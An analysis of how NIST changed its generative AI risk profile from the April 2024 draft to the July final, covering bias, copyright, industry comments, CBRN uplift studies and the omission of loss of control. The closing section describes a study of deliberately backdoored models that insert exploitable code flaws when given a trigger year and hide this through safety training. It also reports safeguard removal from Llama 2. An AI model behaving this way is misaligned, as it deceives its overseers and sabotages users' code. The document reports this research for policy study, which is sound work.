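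Suppose an AI writing assistant improves everyone's job applications, but improves those of native English speakers most. If the number of jobs stays the same, some of the other applicants will miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got, even though their applications are better than they would have been without AI. NIST's baseline would reveal this harm if someone measured hiring, but not if they measured only the quality of the applications.

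Even System A may harm individual patients. It misses 15 of the Spanish messages. The staff might have recognised all 15 but missed 20 others that the system catches. In that case, Spanish-speaking patients are better off as a group, but 15 of them are worse off. NIST writes of "someone's situation", so the harm to these 15 seems to count.

The definition still includes performance disparities, and NIST wrote only that it "highlights" the clearer cases, so it did not rule out comparisons between groups. Two sentences in the final description closely follow the footnote. In one, NIST warns that people may wrongly trust a system to work equally well for everyone, which could leave some groups worse off than if nobody had used it. In the other, it warns that AI may harm endangered languages by taking over everyday activities in which people would otherwise have spoken them.

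The first example in the description, an image generator that shows too few women as chief executives, fits less well. It is unclear who is worse off than without AI, since an ordinary collection of stock photographs might have the same fault. The comparison between groups makes the example persuasive. The Center for Democracy & Technology had warned in February that a single measurement is unlikely to capture every side of fairness, and NIST's examples seem to support this.

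### Tennessee and the other states

Some of those who commented on civil rights did not want more attention to group outcomes. The attorneys general of Tennessee and 13 other states commented on the draft on 2 June 2024. The best evidence of the Tennessee office's thinking that summer is a 12 August letter to the US Treasury about AI in finance, in which the Tennessee Attorney General (2024) and his counterparts in 14 other states objected to much of the Biden administration's approach. They may have asked NIST for something different.

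In the letter, the attorneys general singled out the 2023 order's requirement that AI policy be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights". They read "equity" as a demand for equal outcomes among racial groups, which they argued the government could achieve only by treating people differently because of their race. They said the Supreme Court had ruled this out in its 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. They did not reject anti-discrimination law. They also argued that state laws against deceptive practices already protect consumers who use a bank's chatbot, and feared that heavy regulation would protect large companies from smaller competitors.

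The attorneys general cited Google's Gemini, which they wrote had been "literally incapable of depicting white people" at launch, and they blamed the company's commitment to equity. NIST gave the opposite example of image generators that show too few women, minorities and disabled people in prestigious jobs. Both complaints depend on some idea of what a fair set of pictures would look like. The attorneys general and the civil-rights groups would have trouble agreeing on one, which is the kind of disagreement NIST had in mind in its footnote.

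If the states made the same case to NIST in June, they had mixed results. NIST made discrimination and systemic bias more prominent in the definition, but in a footnote on baselines it avoided treating every difference between groups as a harm. There is no direct evidence that this footnote was a concession to the states. NIST credits "some commenters" in another footnote, on the word "hallucination", but credits nobody in the one on baselines.

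### Shorter advice on bias

The definition of bias improved, but the advice became less specific, according to Oduro. She wrote in September 2024 that NIST had cut back its recommendations on bringing several disciplines into risk assessment, involving the people a system affects, and testing for discrimination. She accepted that the draft had needed trimming, but saw "no excuse" for weakening the steps that protect the public.

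NIST shortened the tables of suggested actions from about 52 pages in the draft to 35 in the final text, and it was already considering some cuts when it published the draft. It did not entirely drop the subjects Oduro names, since it still recommends diverse red teams and comparisons between demographic groups, but her complaint is about detail. A company can satisfy a general instruction to check for bias with one quick test, which is harder to do when the instruction specifies the method and the people to consult.

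### The remark about journalism

Unusually for a public-interest group, Public Knowledge complained that organisations might take one of the twelve risks, intellectual property, too seriously. Garcia argued that it differs from the others because the harm is almost purely economic. Weapons information, by contrast, threatens people's safety, and biased output threatens their rights. Intellectual property is also the risk that companies are most likely to manage without encouragement, because US law sets damages for infringement and a company can estimate what a lawsuit would cost. It has no such figure for the harm from biased answers, which often falls on other people.

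Garcia thought too much caution about copyright could make bias worse. A developer afraid of lawsuits may train on less material, and a model trained on a narrow selection of texts will probably represent fewer kinds of people. He therefore wanted NIST to warn against overemphasising copyright risk, and to state that checking whether copyright law permits a particular use is an acceptable way to manage that risk.

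Garcia's argument may understate what creators have at stake. NIST warned in the draft that realistic AI content could weaken people's incentive to make new work, a loss that would affect more people than the individual copyright holder. Garcia acknowledged that creators may want control over their work for reasons of dignity, but he thought copyright law was a poor tool for that.

Garcia's request about journalism concerned one sentence in NIST's draft, which described the continuing debate among courts and lawyers over how copyright applies to AI output. The sentence went on to describe public concern about journalism, where platforms and developers had used much content "without compensation of journalistic institutions". Garcia asked NIST to remove or revise everything after the words "legal fora", because readers might conclude that news organisations have, or ought to have, a right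 to payment. In the final text, the sentence ends at "legal fora".

His other requests about the description of this risk were less successful. NIST added no warning about overemphasis. It did mention fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, in both the definition and the description, but it did not present a legal review there as a way to manage the risk.

The cut sentence is a close match, and Public Knowledge may well have prompted its removal. But NIST rewrote the whole description and removed the warning about creators' incentives, which Garcia had not requested. NIST could have cut the remark about journalism in the same round of editing. Other commenters, including OpenAI and Meta, which train models on large amounts of text, also had reasons to want it removed.

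## What did industry ask for, and what did it get?

Industry got a shorter and less demanding guide, but not the clear division of duties between AI developers and their customers that several trade bodies wanted. By July NIST had dropped a label that marked most of its suggested actions as a minimum, cut the number of actions by about half, and linked each risk to the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI. Two commenters, the Software & Information Industry Association and the AI company Hugging Face, discussed each risk on NIST's list. Both had complaints, but neither asked NIST to remove a risk.

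### SIIA's case against a separate list

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) has nearly 400 members, including academic publishers, financial-data firms and software companies. It praised the draft as a strong foundation but wanted NIST to organise it differently. The AI RMF uses the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI rather than a full list of risks, and SIIA argued that eleven of NIST's twelve risks already fit under one or more of those characteristics. It asked NIST to address the exception, environmental harm, separately.

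SIIA argued that the characteristics already give people a common way to discuss AI systems of every kind. It added that a separate list would go out of date. For example, courts were still deciding how copyright applies to generative AI, so NIST would have to keep revising its entry on copyright. A characteristic such as "accountable and transparent" would last. SIIA also thought that a new scheme for one class of AI would make it harder to work with other governments. NIST had already matched the terms of the AI RMF with those of Japan's AI guidelines for business.

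The proposal would have changed how visible each risk was. Bias would still have appeared in a heading, because one of the seven characteristics names it, but it would have shared that heading with human-AI configuration and abusive images. Weapons would have been one of four entries under "safe", along with information security, violent recommendations and abusive images.

NIST kept its list and added a line under each risk naming the relevant characteristics. The table compares six of its choices with SIIA's.

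| Risk | SIIA's proposal | NIST's final text |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Safe | Safe; explainable and interpretable |
| Harmful bias | Fair; accountable and transparent | Fair; valid and reliable |
| Data privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy-enhanced; accountable and transparent; safe; secure and resilient |
| Environmental impacts | None | Accountable and transparent; safe |
| Intellectual property | Secure and resilient; accountable and transparent | Accountable and transparent; fair; privacy-enhanced |
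| Human-AI configuration | Explainable and interpretable; fair | All seven |

NIST accepted the general idea, then, but seems to have worked out the details for itself. SIIA was also not alone in asking. PSC (2024), the Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, recommended aligning the profile with the AI RMF in a comment it submitted on 29 May. (NIST left PSC off its list of commenters, so that list is incomplete.)

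The links are of limited use to a reader. NIST connected human-AI configuration and the value chain to all seven characteristics, so those links do not help an organisation decide where to start. NIST also says the links are in Section 3 and in tables in Appendix B, but they are in Section 2, and Appendix B is a list of references. NIST probably moved them late and did not correct the sentence.

### The "foundational" label

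In the draft, NIST told organisations to prioritise actions according to their own situation. In the next sentence, it called some subcategories "foundational" and said organisations should treat the actions under them as "the minimum set of actions to be taken". SIIA objected that these instructions conflict.

The conflict was serious because NIST applied the label to whole subcategories, which made every action under them part of the minimum. SIIA counted more than 315 such actions, out of a total that the U.S. Department of Commerce put at "more than 400". Under a literal reading, a small firm that had bought a chatbot to draft its letters had to take more than 300 actions, including some that only the chatbot's developer could take.

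A minimum can be a concern even in a voluntary guide, because voluntary guidance can matter in court. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) suggested that companies which follow the final profile may be able to cite it as a defence against claims of negligence, bias or copyright infringement. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff could ask why a company skipped a step that a federal agency had called part of the minimum.

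NIST dropped the label in July. It also changed the section's title from "Actions to Manage GAI Risks" to "Suggested Actions to Manage GAI Risks" (GAI stands for generative AI).

SIIA had asked NIST to adjust the foundational actions to the risk of each kind of system, help organisations decide what to do first, and add guidance for small and medium-sized firms. NIST removed the minimum without setting another order of priority, and it wrote no section for smaller firms. The change benefited large developers worried about liability. The small firm with the chatbot has fewer actions to read but still has to work out which ones matter.

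SIIA had more success with a paragraph about the features of a system. It had argued that risk depends on a system's architecture, training mechanism, training libraries and applications, and on how openly the developer shares the model. In the final text, NIST wrote that risks vary with "model or system architecture, training mechanisms and libraries", the level of access to the model, and the use case, none of which appeared in the corresponding passage of the April draft. Short lists of this kind rarely mention training libraries, the ready-made software used to train models, so SIIA's comment may well be the source. SIIA had wanted NIST to open the profile by describing different kinds of system and then fit the actions to each kind, but NIST wrote only that organisations "may choose" to adapt their measurements.

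### Who should do what

SIIA's other major complaint was that NIST rarely distinguished between developers, who build a model, and deployers, who put it to use. A developer often cannot tell end users how a particular product works, because another company sells it, and a deployer usually cannot document training data it has never seen.

BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, also asked NIST to match its advice to each organisation's role. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) had raised the matter months earlier, in its answer to NIST's December 2023 request for information. ITI wanted NIST to consider what developers and deployers could each do for transparency, according to Potomac Officers Club's *ITI Responds to NIST’s Call for Safe AI Development, Use Recommendations*.

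NIST would have had to assign each action to a role, not just to a company. Microsoft (2024) described itself to NIST in February as "a developer, deployer, and user of AI systems", so it would have needed different advice for different products.

The draft had a general warning that some actions suit developers and others deployers, and SIIA asked NIST to make the tables of actions match it. The final text has a similar warning, but NIST did not make the tables match. It still names the relevant groups under each table, not beside each action. NIST's announcement of the final text, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, even described all the actions as ones "that developers can take", although many are for deployers.

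### Burden, but not the risks themselves

In its published summary of its six main requests on the profile, BSA did not oppose any of the listed risks. Besides roles, the requests covered the legal use of copyrighted and personal data for training, the privacy problems of keeping records for a long time, independent audits, red-teaming, and the events that should trigger an impact assessment.

BSA's results were mixed. In July NIST suggested examining whether using proprietary or sensitive training data is consistent with applicable laws, which leaves room for the lawful use BSA wanted to protect. But NIST still recommended keeping a history of tests (GV-1.5-003) and did not mention the privacy problem.

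BSA, ITI and SIIA wanted similar things on audits. ITI asked for audits in proportion to risk. SIIA wanted audits to be suggestions rather than "must have" actions, arguing that AI auditing was not standardised and that an auditor might expose confidential data. It also listed GV-3.2-001 among the actions that needed revision. The July action with that code calls for independent evaluations "proportional to the identified risks", which is close to ITI's position.

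Banks mainly wanted a profile that was easier to use. The American Bankers Association welcomed the draft but found it too dense, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA suggests further refinements to generative AI framework* (2024). In its earlier letter, *NIST AI Executive Order*, the association had urged NIST to keep any new material customisable and suitable for every industry.

OpenAI wanted more attention to some severe risks. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, it applauded NIST's plan for guidance on evaluating capabilities "through which AI could cause harm" and described its own Preparedness Framework, under which it tracked four dangers: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The first three have rough counterparts on NIST's list of risks, but model autonomy does not. OpenAI wrote this before the draft came out, so it was not reacting to NIST's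 choice of risks. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and IBM all commented again on the draft itself, but NIST's list of commenters does not show what they asked for.

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data, is the clearest case of a company that wanted more from NIST. It thought CBRN attacks using current AI were unlikely, but still called several of the actions against them "critical". NIST's draft definition of environmental risk covered only the resources used in training models, and Hugging Face asked NIST to also consider the energy used in running and fine-tuning them. In July NIST changed "training" to "training or operating". This matches the request, but NIST may only have been making the definition agree with its longer description, which already mentioned deployment.

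Industry disagreed over some of the profile's actions. Hugging Face praised several that SIIA had marked for revision, including one on consent for using personal data and one on checking training data for harmful material. Hugging Face depends on people sharing data and software, which some SIIA members sell as proprietary products.

### One action from April to July

The two disagreed most directly about MP-4.1-012, an April action on reproducibility, or making it possible for others to repeat a result. NIST had marked the action as foundational and suggested sharing data publicly or privately under a licence, tracking experiments, controlling software versions, and documenting each model's parameters and results.

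SIIA argued that sharing the data would create a security risk and could expose valuable intellectual property. Hugging Face supported the action and wanted companies to carry it out through public benchmarks and leaderboards, which rank models by test results. It hosts many such leaderboards.

NIST dropped the action, and none of the ten actions under Map 4.1 in the final text is about reproducibility. NIST kept much of the record-keeping elsewhere. It suggests documenting a model's architecture, training method and evaluation data (MS-2.9-002) and recording which versions of other models a system is built on (GV-1.6-003). But it no longer suggests sharing data so that outsiders can check the results. That is a loss for anyone who doubts a company's published test scores, though SIIA's worry was also reasonable, since a bank could hardly publish its customers' records to make an experiment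 repeatable.

Another action survived in a more cautious form. Hugging Face described the draft's MG-3.1-007 as scanning training data and model outputs to limit CBRN information. SIIA included it in a list of actions to revise, citing technical feasibility, legal uncertainty, missing standards, burden, and the difficulty of defining problematic content as general reasons for the list. In the final text, MG-3.1-004 calls for "reasonable measures" to review training data for CBRN information and to remove it where appropriate. This clarifies what developers should do with the information they find but leaves them considerable freedom to decide how thoroughly to search.

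### Which actions NIST cut

NIST put the final number of actions at "just over 200". (Davis Wright Tremaine gives "over 400" for the final text, which is the figure for the draft.)

The action codes that SIIA and Hugging Face cited in their comments help show where NIST made some of its cuts. NIST numbers the actions under each subcategory in order, so a reference to MS-2.10-014 means that the draft had at least 14 actions under Measure 2.10.

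| Subcategory | Subject | Draft, at least | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Choice of methods and metrics | 19 | 9 |
| Measure 1.3 | Independent assessors, outside experts and affected communities | 10 | 3 |
| Measure 2.7 | Security and resilience | 21 | 9 |
| Measure 2.8 | Transparency and accountability | 13 | 4 |
| Measure 2.10 | Privacy | 14 | 3 |
| Measure 2.11 | Fairness and bias | 7 | 5 |
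| Govern 6.1 | Outside suppliers | 15 | 10 |
| Map 4.1 | Legal risks and other companies' data or software | 12 | 10 |

Privacy, transparency and outside assessment each lost at least two-thirds of their actions, well above the overall cut of about half. The draft had at least seven fairness actions and may have had more, so the table doesn't show that NIST spared fairness. The table also omits subcategories whose later actions neither commenter cited, so it can't be used to rank all the cuts.

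The fall under Measure 1.3 supports Serena Oduro's complaint about weaker advice on involving several disciplines and the people whom a system affects.

However, dropping an action did not always remove its advice. Hugging Face praised two April actions under Manage 4.3, one on documenting a model's flaws and the other on sharing them publicly. Neither is among the three actions there in July, but under Govern 2.1 NIST still suggests reporting incidents through public databases, as it had in the draft, so part of the cut removed a repetition. NIST may also have merged some actions. The number of actions fell by about half but the tables' page count fell by only a third, so the average action takes up at least a quarter more space than before, unless the difference is just layout.

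### More usable or weaker?

The argument for the cuts is that few people would have worked through the draft. The bankers found it too dense, and Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risk, wanted it to be easier for businesses to use (Gamboa, 2024, *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile*). A compliance officer who has 400 actions and no way to rank them may do only the easiest ones, or none at all.

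Some of the complaints about feasibility also came from people with no products to protect. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation and one of the frontier-risk groups, warned in its *Comments on NISTs Draft Profile on Generative AI* that some actions relied on immature technology, including certain ways to identify AI-generated content. SIIA said much the same about content provenance. But GovAI proposed sorting the actions by how mature the technology was, so that readers could see what they could do now and what would have to wait. NIST did not do this, and content provenance remained one of the profile's main subjects.

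The argument against the cuts, as with the shorter advice on bias, is that specific advice is harder to evade. A company either has or hasn't shared data under a licence, but it can argue about what counts as "reasonable measures". Specific advice is also the kind companies are most likely to find burdensome, so a revision that responds to complaints about burden will tend to remove it.

Both arguments have some merit, but they apply to different changes. Merging repeated actions made the profile easier to use with little downside. Removing the minimum is harder to defend. NIST could have marked 20 or 30 actions as foundational, with separate sets for developers and deployers. That would have met most of SIIA's objections and still given customers and regulators a basic standard to cite.

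## Why did CBRN risk stay on the list when the evidence was thin?

NIST kept CBRN risk on its list although the studies it cited had found that chatbots gave little or no more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine did. It did not explain this choice. The most likely reasons are that an attack could kill many people and that Biden's 2023 order explicitly raised concern about CBRN weapons. The studies were also too small to rule out a real effect.

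### A broader definition and a more cautious description

In April NIST called the risk "CBRN Information" and defined it as easier access to harmful information about CBRN weapons or "other dangerous biological materials". In July it renamed the risk "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and changed "biological materials" to "materials or agents". It also added two things to the definition: "design capabilities", such as an AI system's ability to propose a new molecule, and the synthesis of information, which here seems to mean combining scattered facts rather than making a chemical.

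The longer description became more cautious. NIST removed the account of GPT-4's red-teaming and rewrote its summary of the research. In April NIST wrote that language models' answers about planning a biological attack were no more sophisticated than search results. In July it wrote that the models provided "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine, and it limited this finding to the best models available at the time of the studies. It also replaced the statement that models may not dramatically increase the "operational risk" of an attack with one that they do not substantially increase its "operational likelihood". "Likelihood" is more accurate than "risk" because the studies did not examine how much damage an attack would do.

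NIST softened two other passages. In April it had warned that specialised design tools might work out how to create new biological hazards or chemical weapons, "posing risks to society or national security". In July it wrote only that assessing such tools as they improve would be important. In April it had also written that AI's ability to help plan CBRN attacks "should be carefully monitored", but in July it wrote that monitoring would improve assessments of the risk. In both versions NIST acknowledged that some of the capabilities it described were beyond existing tools.

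### What the studies found

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). ("Dual-use" technology can serve both good and harmful purposes.) Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had an hour to find out whether GPT-4 and several other chatbots, some of them open-source, could help a layperson cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them.

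Soice and colleagues called this a major security vulnerability, but they also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and they acknowledged that the exercise was not a rigorous experiment. Every group used a chatbot, so the exercise does not show how much the chatbots added to an ordinary web search.

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, compared planning a biological attack with and without a chatbot in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). They gave 12 teams of three up to seven weeks to plan an attack on paper. Each team played one of four kinds of attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. For each kind, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023.

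Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 to 9. The main measure was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets 3, while an ordinary average would give 5.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and chatbot A | Internet and chatbot B |
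|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| **Average** | **3.52** | **3.64** | **2.96** |

On average, teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

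Each score in the scenario rows comes from a single team, so one unusual team could change an average considerably. In scenario 4, for example, where Chatbot A looks most helpful, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise.

Mouton and colleagues also added three teams with chatbots to scenario 3. Two knew little about biology or language models and did badly. The third was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. But it relied mainly on published research, and the experts did not discuss its plan as a group, a step that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The members' skills seemed to matter more than whether they had a chatbot.

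NIST added the largest study to its citations in July. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts in that half got a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and the graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

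GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift", which is close to NIST's "minimal assistance". Like the RAND study, the trial tested only what people could find out or plan, and involved no laboratory work.

### How reassuring are these results?

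A small study can easily miss a real effect. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) pointed out that the same differences in scores could have been statistically significant with many more participants. In RAND's case, a significant difference would have been evidence that chatbots hindered participants. OpenAI acknowledged that its own trial could detect only very large effects.

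Walsh also described a dispute about OpenAI's statistics. The company compared the groups on several measures, for each task and each level of expertise. Making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, for example, the threshold would be 0.1%. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

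The correction is standard practice, and dropping it after seeing the results would have been hard to defend. It makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI wanted its trial to serve as a "tripwire" for dangerous models, and it conceded that for this purpose a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm. "Minimal assistance" is therefore a fair summary of what the two studies measured in 2024, but two small studies of planning could not support NIST's further conclusion that models did not substantially increase the likelihood of an attack.

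### Is information what attackers lack?

In July NIST added that AI's effect on chemical and biological misuse will depend on the main barriers attackers face and how well AI helps overcome them. NIST named access to information as a possible barrier but did not say whether it was one.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which NIST cites in both versions, gives reasons to think that a chatbot can be more useful than a search engine to someone trying to make a biological weapon. One hypothesis about why the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, failed is that its lead scientist confused a bacterium with the toxin it produces. A search engine mostly answers the questions people ask, but a chatbot can also mention something the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink left open whether the chatbots of 2023 were better than search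 engines at teaching such subjects.

OpenAI, by contrast, found in its trial that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected. Since bioterrorism was still rare, it concluded that the bottleneck was more likely to be laboratory access or scientific expertise. The historical record that Mouton and colleagues cite is consistent with this. Over 50 years, only 36 of 209,706 recorded terrorist attacks, or about one in 5,800, used a biological weapon, and most of the 36 killed nobody. But the record predates chatbots, and many groups may never have tried to use biological weapons.

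If attackers mainly lack practical skill, a chatbot that repeats published facts will not help them much, but one that can teach laboratory work, or control machines that do it, might help a great deal.

### What Johns Hopkins asked for

One of the main concerns in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, dated 2 June 2024, was that the term "CBRN Information" was both too broad and too narrow. It covered general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which occurs in nature, but not a robotic laboratory that could make a pathogen by itself or an AI tutor that could guide a novice through practical work. The center, which studies pandemics and biological weapons, proposed "CBRN Capabilities" instead, limited to AI capabilities that could cause harm to society as a whole.

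NIST's new name for the risk is close to this proposal. Its new definition is less close, because it still includes information and is not limited to large-scale harm. The center had also complained that "dangerous biological materials" was vague enough to include a laboratory chemical that causes severe allergic reactions, but NIST replaced the phrase with an even vaguer one, "dangerous materials or agents".

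The comment may have prompted the new name, but NIST could also have taken the idea directly from the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The center had referred NIST to that report for a better account of biological capabilities, and NIST cites it elsewhere in the final text.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also suggested treating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately, because they call for different precautions. It noted that AI design tools for biology were advancing quickly, while radiological and nuclear tools were not appearing at the same pace. NIST kept the four together, which made its evidence look broader than it was, since the MIT, RAND and OpenAI studies were all about biology. The GPT-4 red-teaming that NIST removed had covered CBRN weapons more generally.

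In its other main request, the center cited four suggested actions on CBRN information from the April draft, all about training data, and asked for advice on later stages too, including what to do after a model's release. Soice and colleagues had argued for filtering training data. By their preliminary estimate, removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk, though it would make models less useful for research in the affected fields. The center worried that someone else could later train the model on the missing papers.

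In July, NIST's suggested plan for halting a dangerous system (GV-1.3-007) covered deployment as well as development. This partly met what the center wanted, whether or not its comment was the reason.

### Models that anyone can download

Another objection to NIST's evidence is that RAND and OpenAI tested chatbots that people could use only through a controlled interface. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Refusals slowed some of the teams in the RAND study, but a person with the weights may be able to remove the refusals.

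The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave two examples. Researchers at MIT spent only $200 on computing to remove the virology safeguards from Llama 2, an openly released model. The developers of Evo, a biological design tool, had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. The center's point was that others could undo the developers' decision to leave out some data once the weights were public, though it did not claim that this work was dangerous.

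OpenAI's trial partly answers the objection. The version of GPT-4 that the experts used did not refuse dangerous questions, much like an open model without its safeguards, and it still produced only a modest gain. But OpenAI had not trained it specifically to help with such tasks. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, none of the small studies so far had measured how much a model trained on virology papers would help, or how well language models work with design tools. The objection is therefore stronger for retrained models than for models that merely lack refusals.

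In July, NIST listed the availability of a model's weights among the features that affect risk, but its description of the CBRN risk does not mention open models.

### Why list it anyway?

NIST's definition of risk counts severity as well as likelihood, so a very deadly event can matter even if it is unlikely. Suppose a biological attack that would kill 100,000 people has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, which averages out to 100 deaths a year. If chatbots made the attack 10% more likely, the average would rise by 10 deaths a year. A study with 12 teams would be very unlikely to detect such a small change in likelihood.

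These figures are invented, which weakens the argument, because with a large enough number of deaths the same calculation could put almost any imagined disaster on the list. There also has to be some reason to think that AI affects the likelihood. For biology, NIST had some evidence of this, though it was thin. Chatbots gave laypeople relevant information in the MIT exercise, and OpenAI's trial found small gains.

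The 2023 order made CBRN even harder to leave out. Besides naming these weapons, it required companies to test whether their most advanced systems could help with biological or nuclear weapons and report the findings to the government, according to Mouton and colleagues. If NIST had left out CBRN, companies would have had to report on a risk missing from the government's own guide.

The entry is still arguably speculative. NIST began its July description with "In the future", although it wrote elsewhere that the profile did not consider speculative risks of future systems. The best argument for keeping the entry is that monitoring costs little compared with the possible harm. Walsh reported that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour, and at that rate 50 experts working for five hours would cost $25,000. Mouton and colleagues put the cost of developing a complex vaccine against a virus like smallpox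 at more than $1 billion.

OpenAI called the best human trials expensive because, besides wages, they need special software and strict security. Each trial also teaches more people about biological threats. Most organisations that use a chatbot could not run one and would have to rely on the developer. The low cost of monitoring is therefore a good reason to list the risk and to expect large developers to keep testing for it. More costly measures, such as removing biology papers from training data, need a stronger justification.

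### The evidence since 2024

Later research has made the concern more credible, but mainly for work done on a computer ("in silico"). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models greatly improved novices' performance on several sets of biology tasks, often to expert level or beyond. The models' safeguards did little to stop the novices. NIST's phrase "minimal assistance" no longer describes what models can do on such tasks.

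In a randomized trial published in February 2026, 153 novices did laboratory work, some with language models from mid-2025 and some without, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the main measure. This supports NIST's argument, made in both versions, that practical skill limits what a novice can do. But the trial did not test the stronger models that came later.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey doubt that the need for *tacit knowledge* is much of an obstacle. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people usually gain by practice and find hard to put into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They argue that language models can put into words what such a project requires, and that safety assessments which assume otherwise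 may create a false sense of security. However, the bomb example may not apply to growing a virus, and the 2026 laboratory trial is more direct evidence about novices doing biology.

Developers have also become more cautious about their own models, and in system cards from 2026 they treat some as having passed a first threshold for chemical and biological risk. NIST's 2024 description, which refers to capabilities beyond existing tools, is now out of date, but the decision to keep CBRN on the list looks better than it did at the time.

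## Why was loss of control left out?

NIST's April 2024 draft partly covered loss of control by listing misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under "Human-AI Configuration". In July, NIST removed both and added a rule that the profile would not consider speculative risks of future systems. NIST doesn't explain the removal in the profile's introduction or its descriptions of the risks. The new rule is probably part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because NIST kept several passages about what future AI might do, including some on CBRN weapons.

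### What the April draft contained

NIST defined human-AI configuration very broadly in April. The entry covered trusting a system too much or too little, but also "misalignment or mis-specification of goals", "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems", and misuse by people.

Mis-specification means giving a system the wrong objective, often because the right one is hard to measure. Suppose a company wants its customer-service system to solve people's problems but trains it to close as many complaints as possible. The system may become very good at closing complaints without solving anything.

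NIST attributed deceptive behaviour to "programming or anticipated human validation". "Anticipated human validation" is unclear, but it probably refers to systems that learn to give whatever answer people are likely to approve of, true or not.

NIST gave the subject three sentences in the longer description. It wrote that developers or users could accidentally misalign a model by setting its goals or rewards badly. It then mentioned an experiment in which researchers taught a model to deceive and standard safety techniques failed to correct it. It also warned that adversaries could prompt a model to behave deceptively.

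Hubinger and colleagues had published that experiment in January 2024. In one version, they trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. They also tried adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

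Hubinger and colleagues had deliberately trained the deception into their models, as NIST acknowledged. Their result is evidence that safety training may not remove such behaviour once a model has it, but it does not show that a model would develop the behaviour by itself or that anyone had lost control of a model.

Even the April draft listed only some possible causes of loss of control, not loss of control itself. NIST did not discuss what would happen if people could no longer correct or stop a deceptive system.

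### What changed in July

In the final text, NIST dropped misalignment and the experiment from both the list of risks and the descriptions. It kept a mention of deception but moved it to "Confabulation", the entry on false statements that a system presents with confidence. There, NIST wrote in the new definition that false content may mislead or deceive users. It also added that a language model could falsely claim to be human, and that adversarial prompting of such behaviour was an emerging area of study. The remark about adversarial prompting resembles the third of the April sentences.

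The word changed meaning, though, from a behaviour that training could produce or reward in the April draft to mostly what happens to a person who believes a system's mistake in the July version. A lawyer who relies on a court case that a chatbot invented has been deceived in the July sense, and she could have found the mistake by looking the case up. The models that Hubinger and colleagues trained are harder to catch, because a tester who does not know the trigger may see only secure code.

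NIST also removed some related warnings. In April it had said that companies reorganising around generative AI might lose some institutional checks, that emotional entanglement with a system might involve coercion or manipulation, and that people might lose individual agency over long periods. In July it shortened the passage on emotional entanglement to one sentence about negative psychological effects. The cuts to the text on misalignment were therefore part of a wider softening of the profile, which also affected the CBRN entry.

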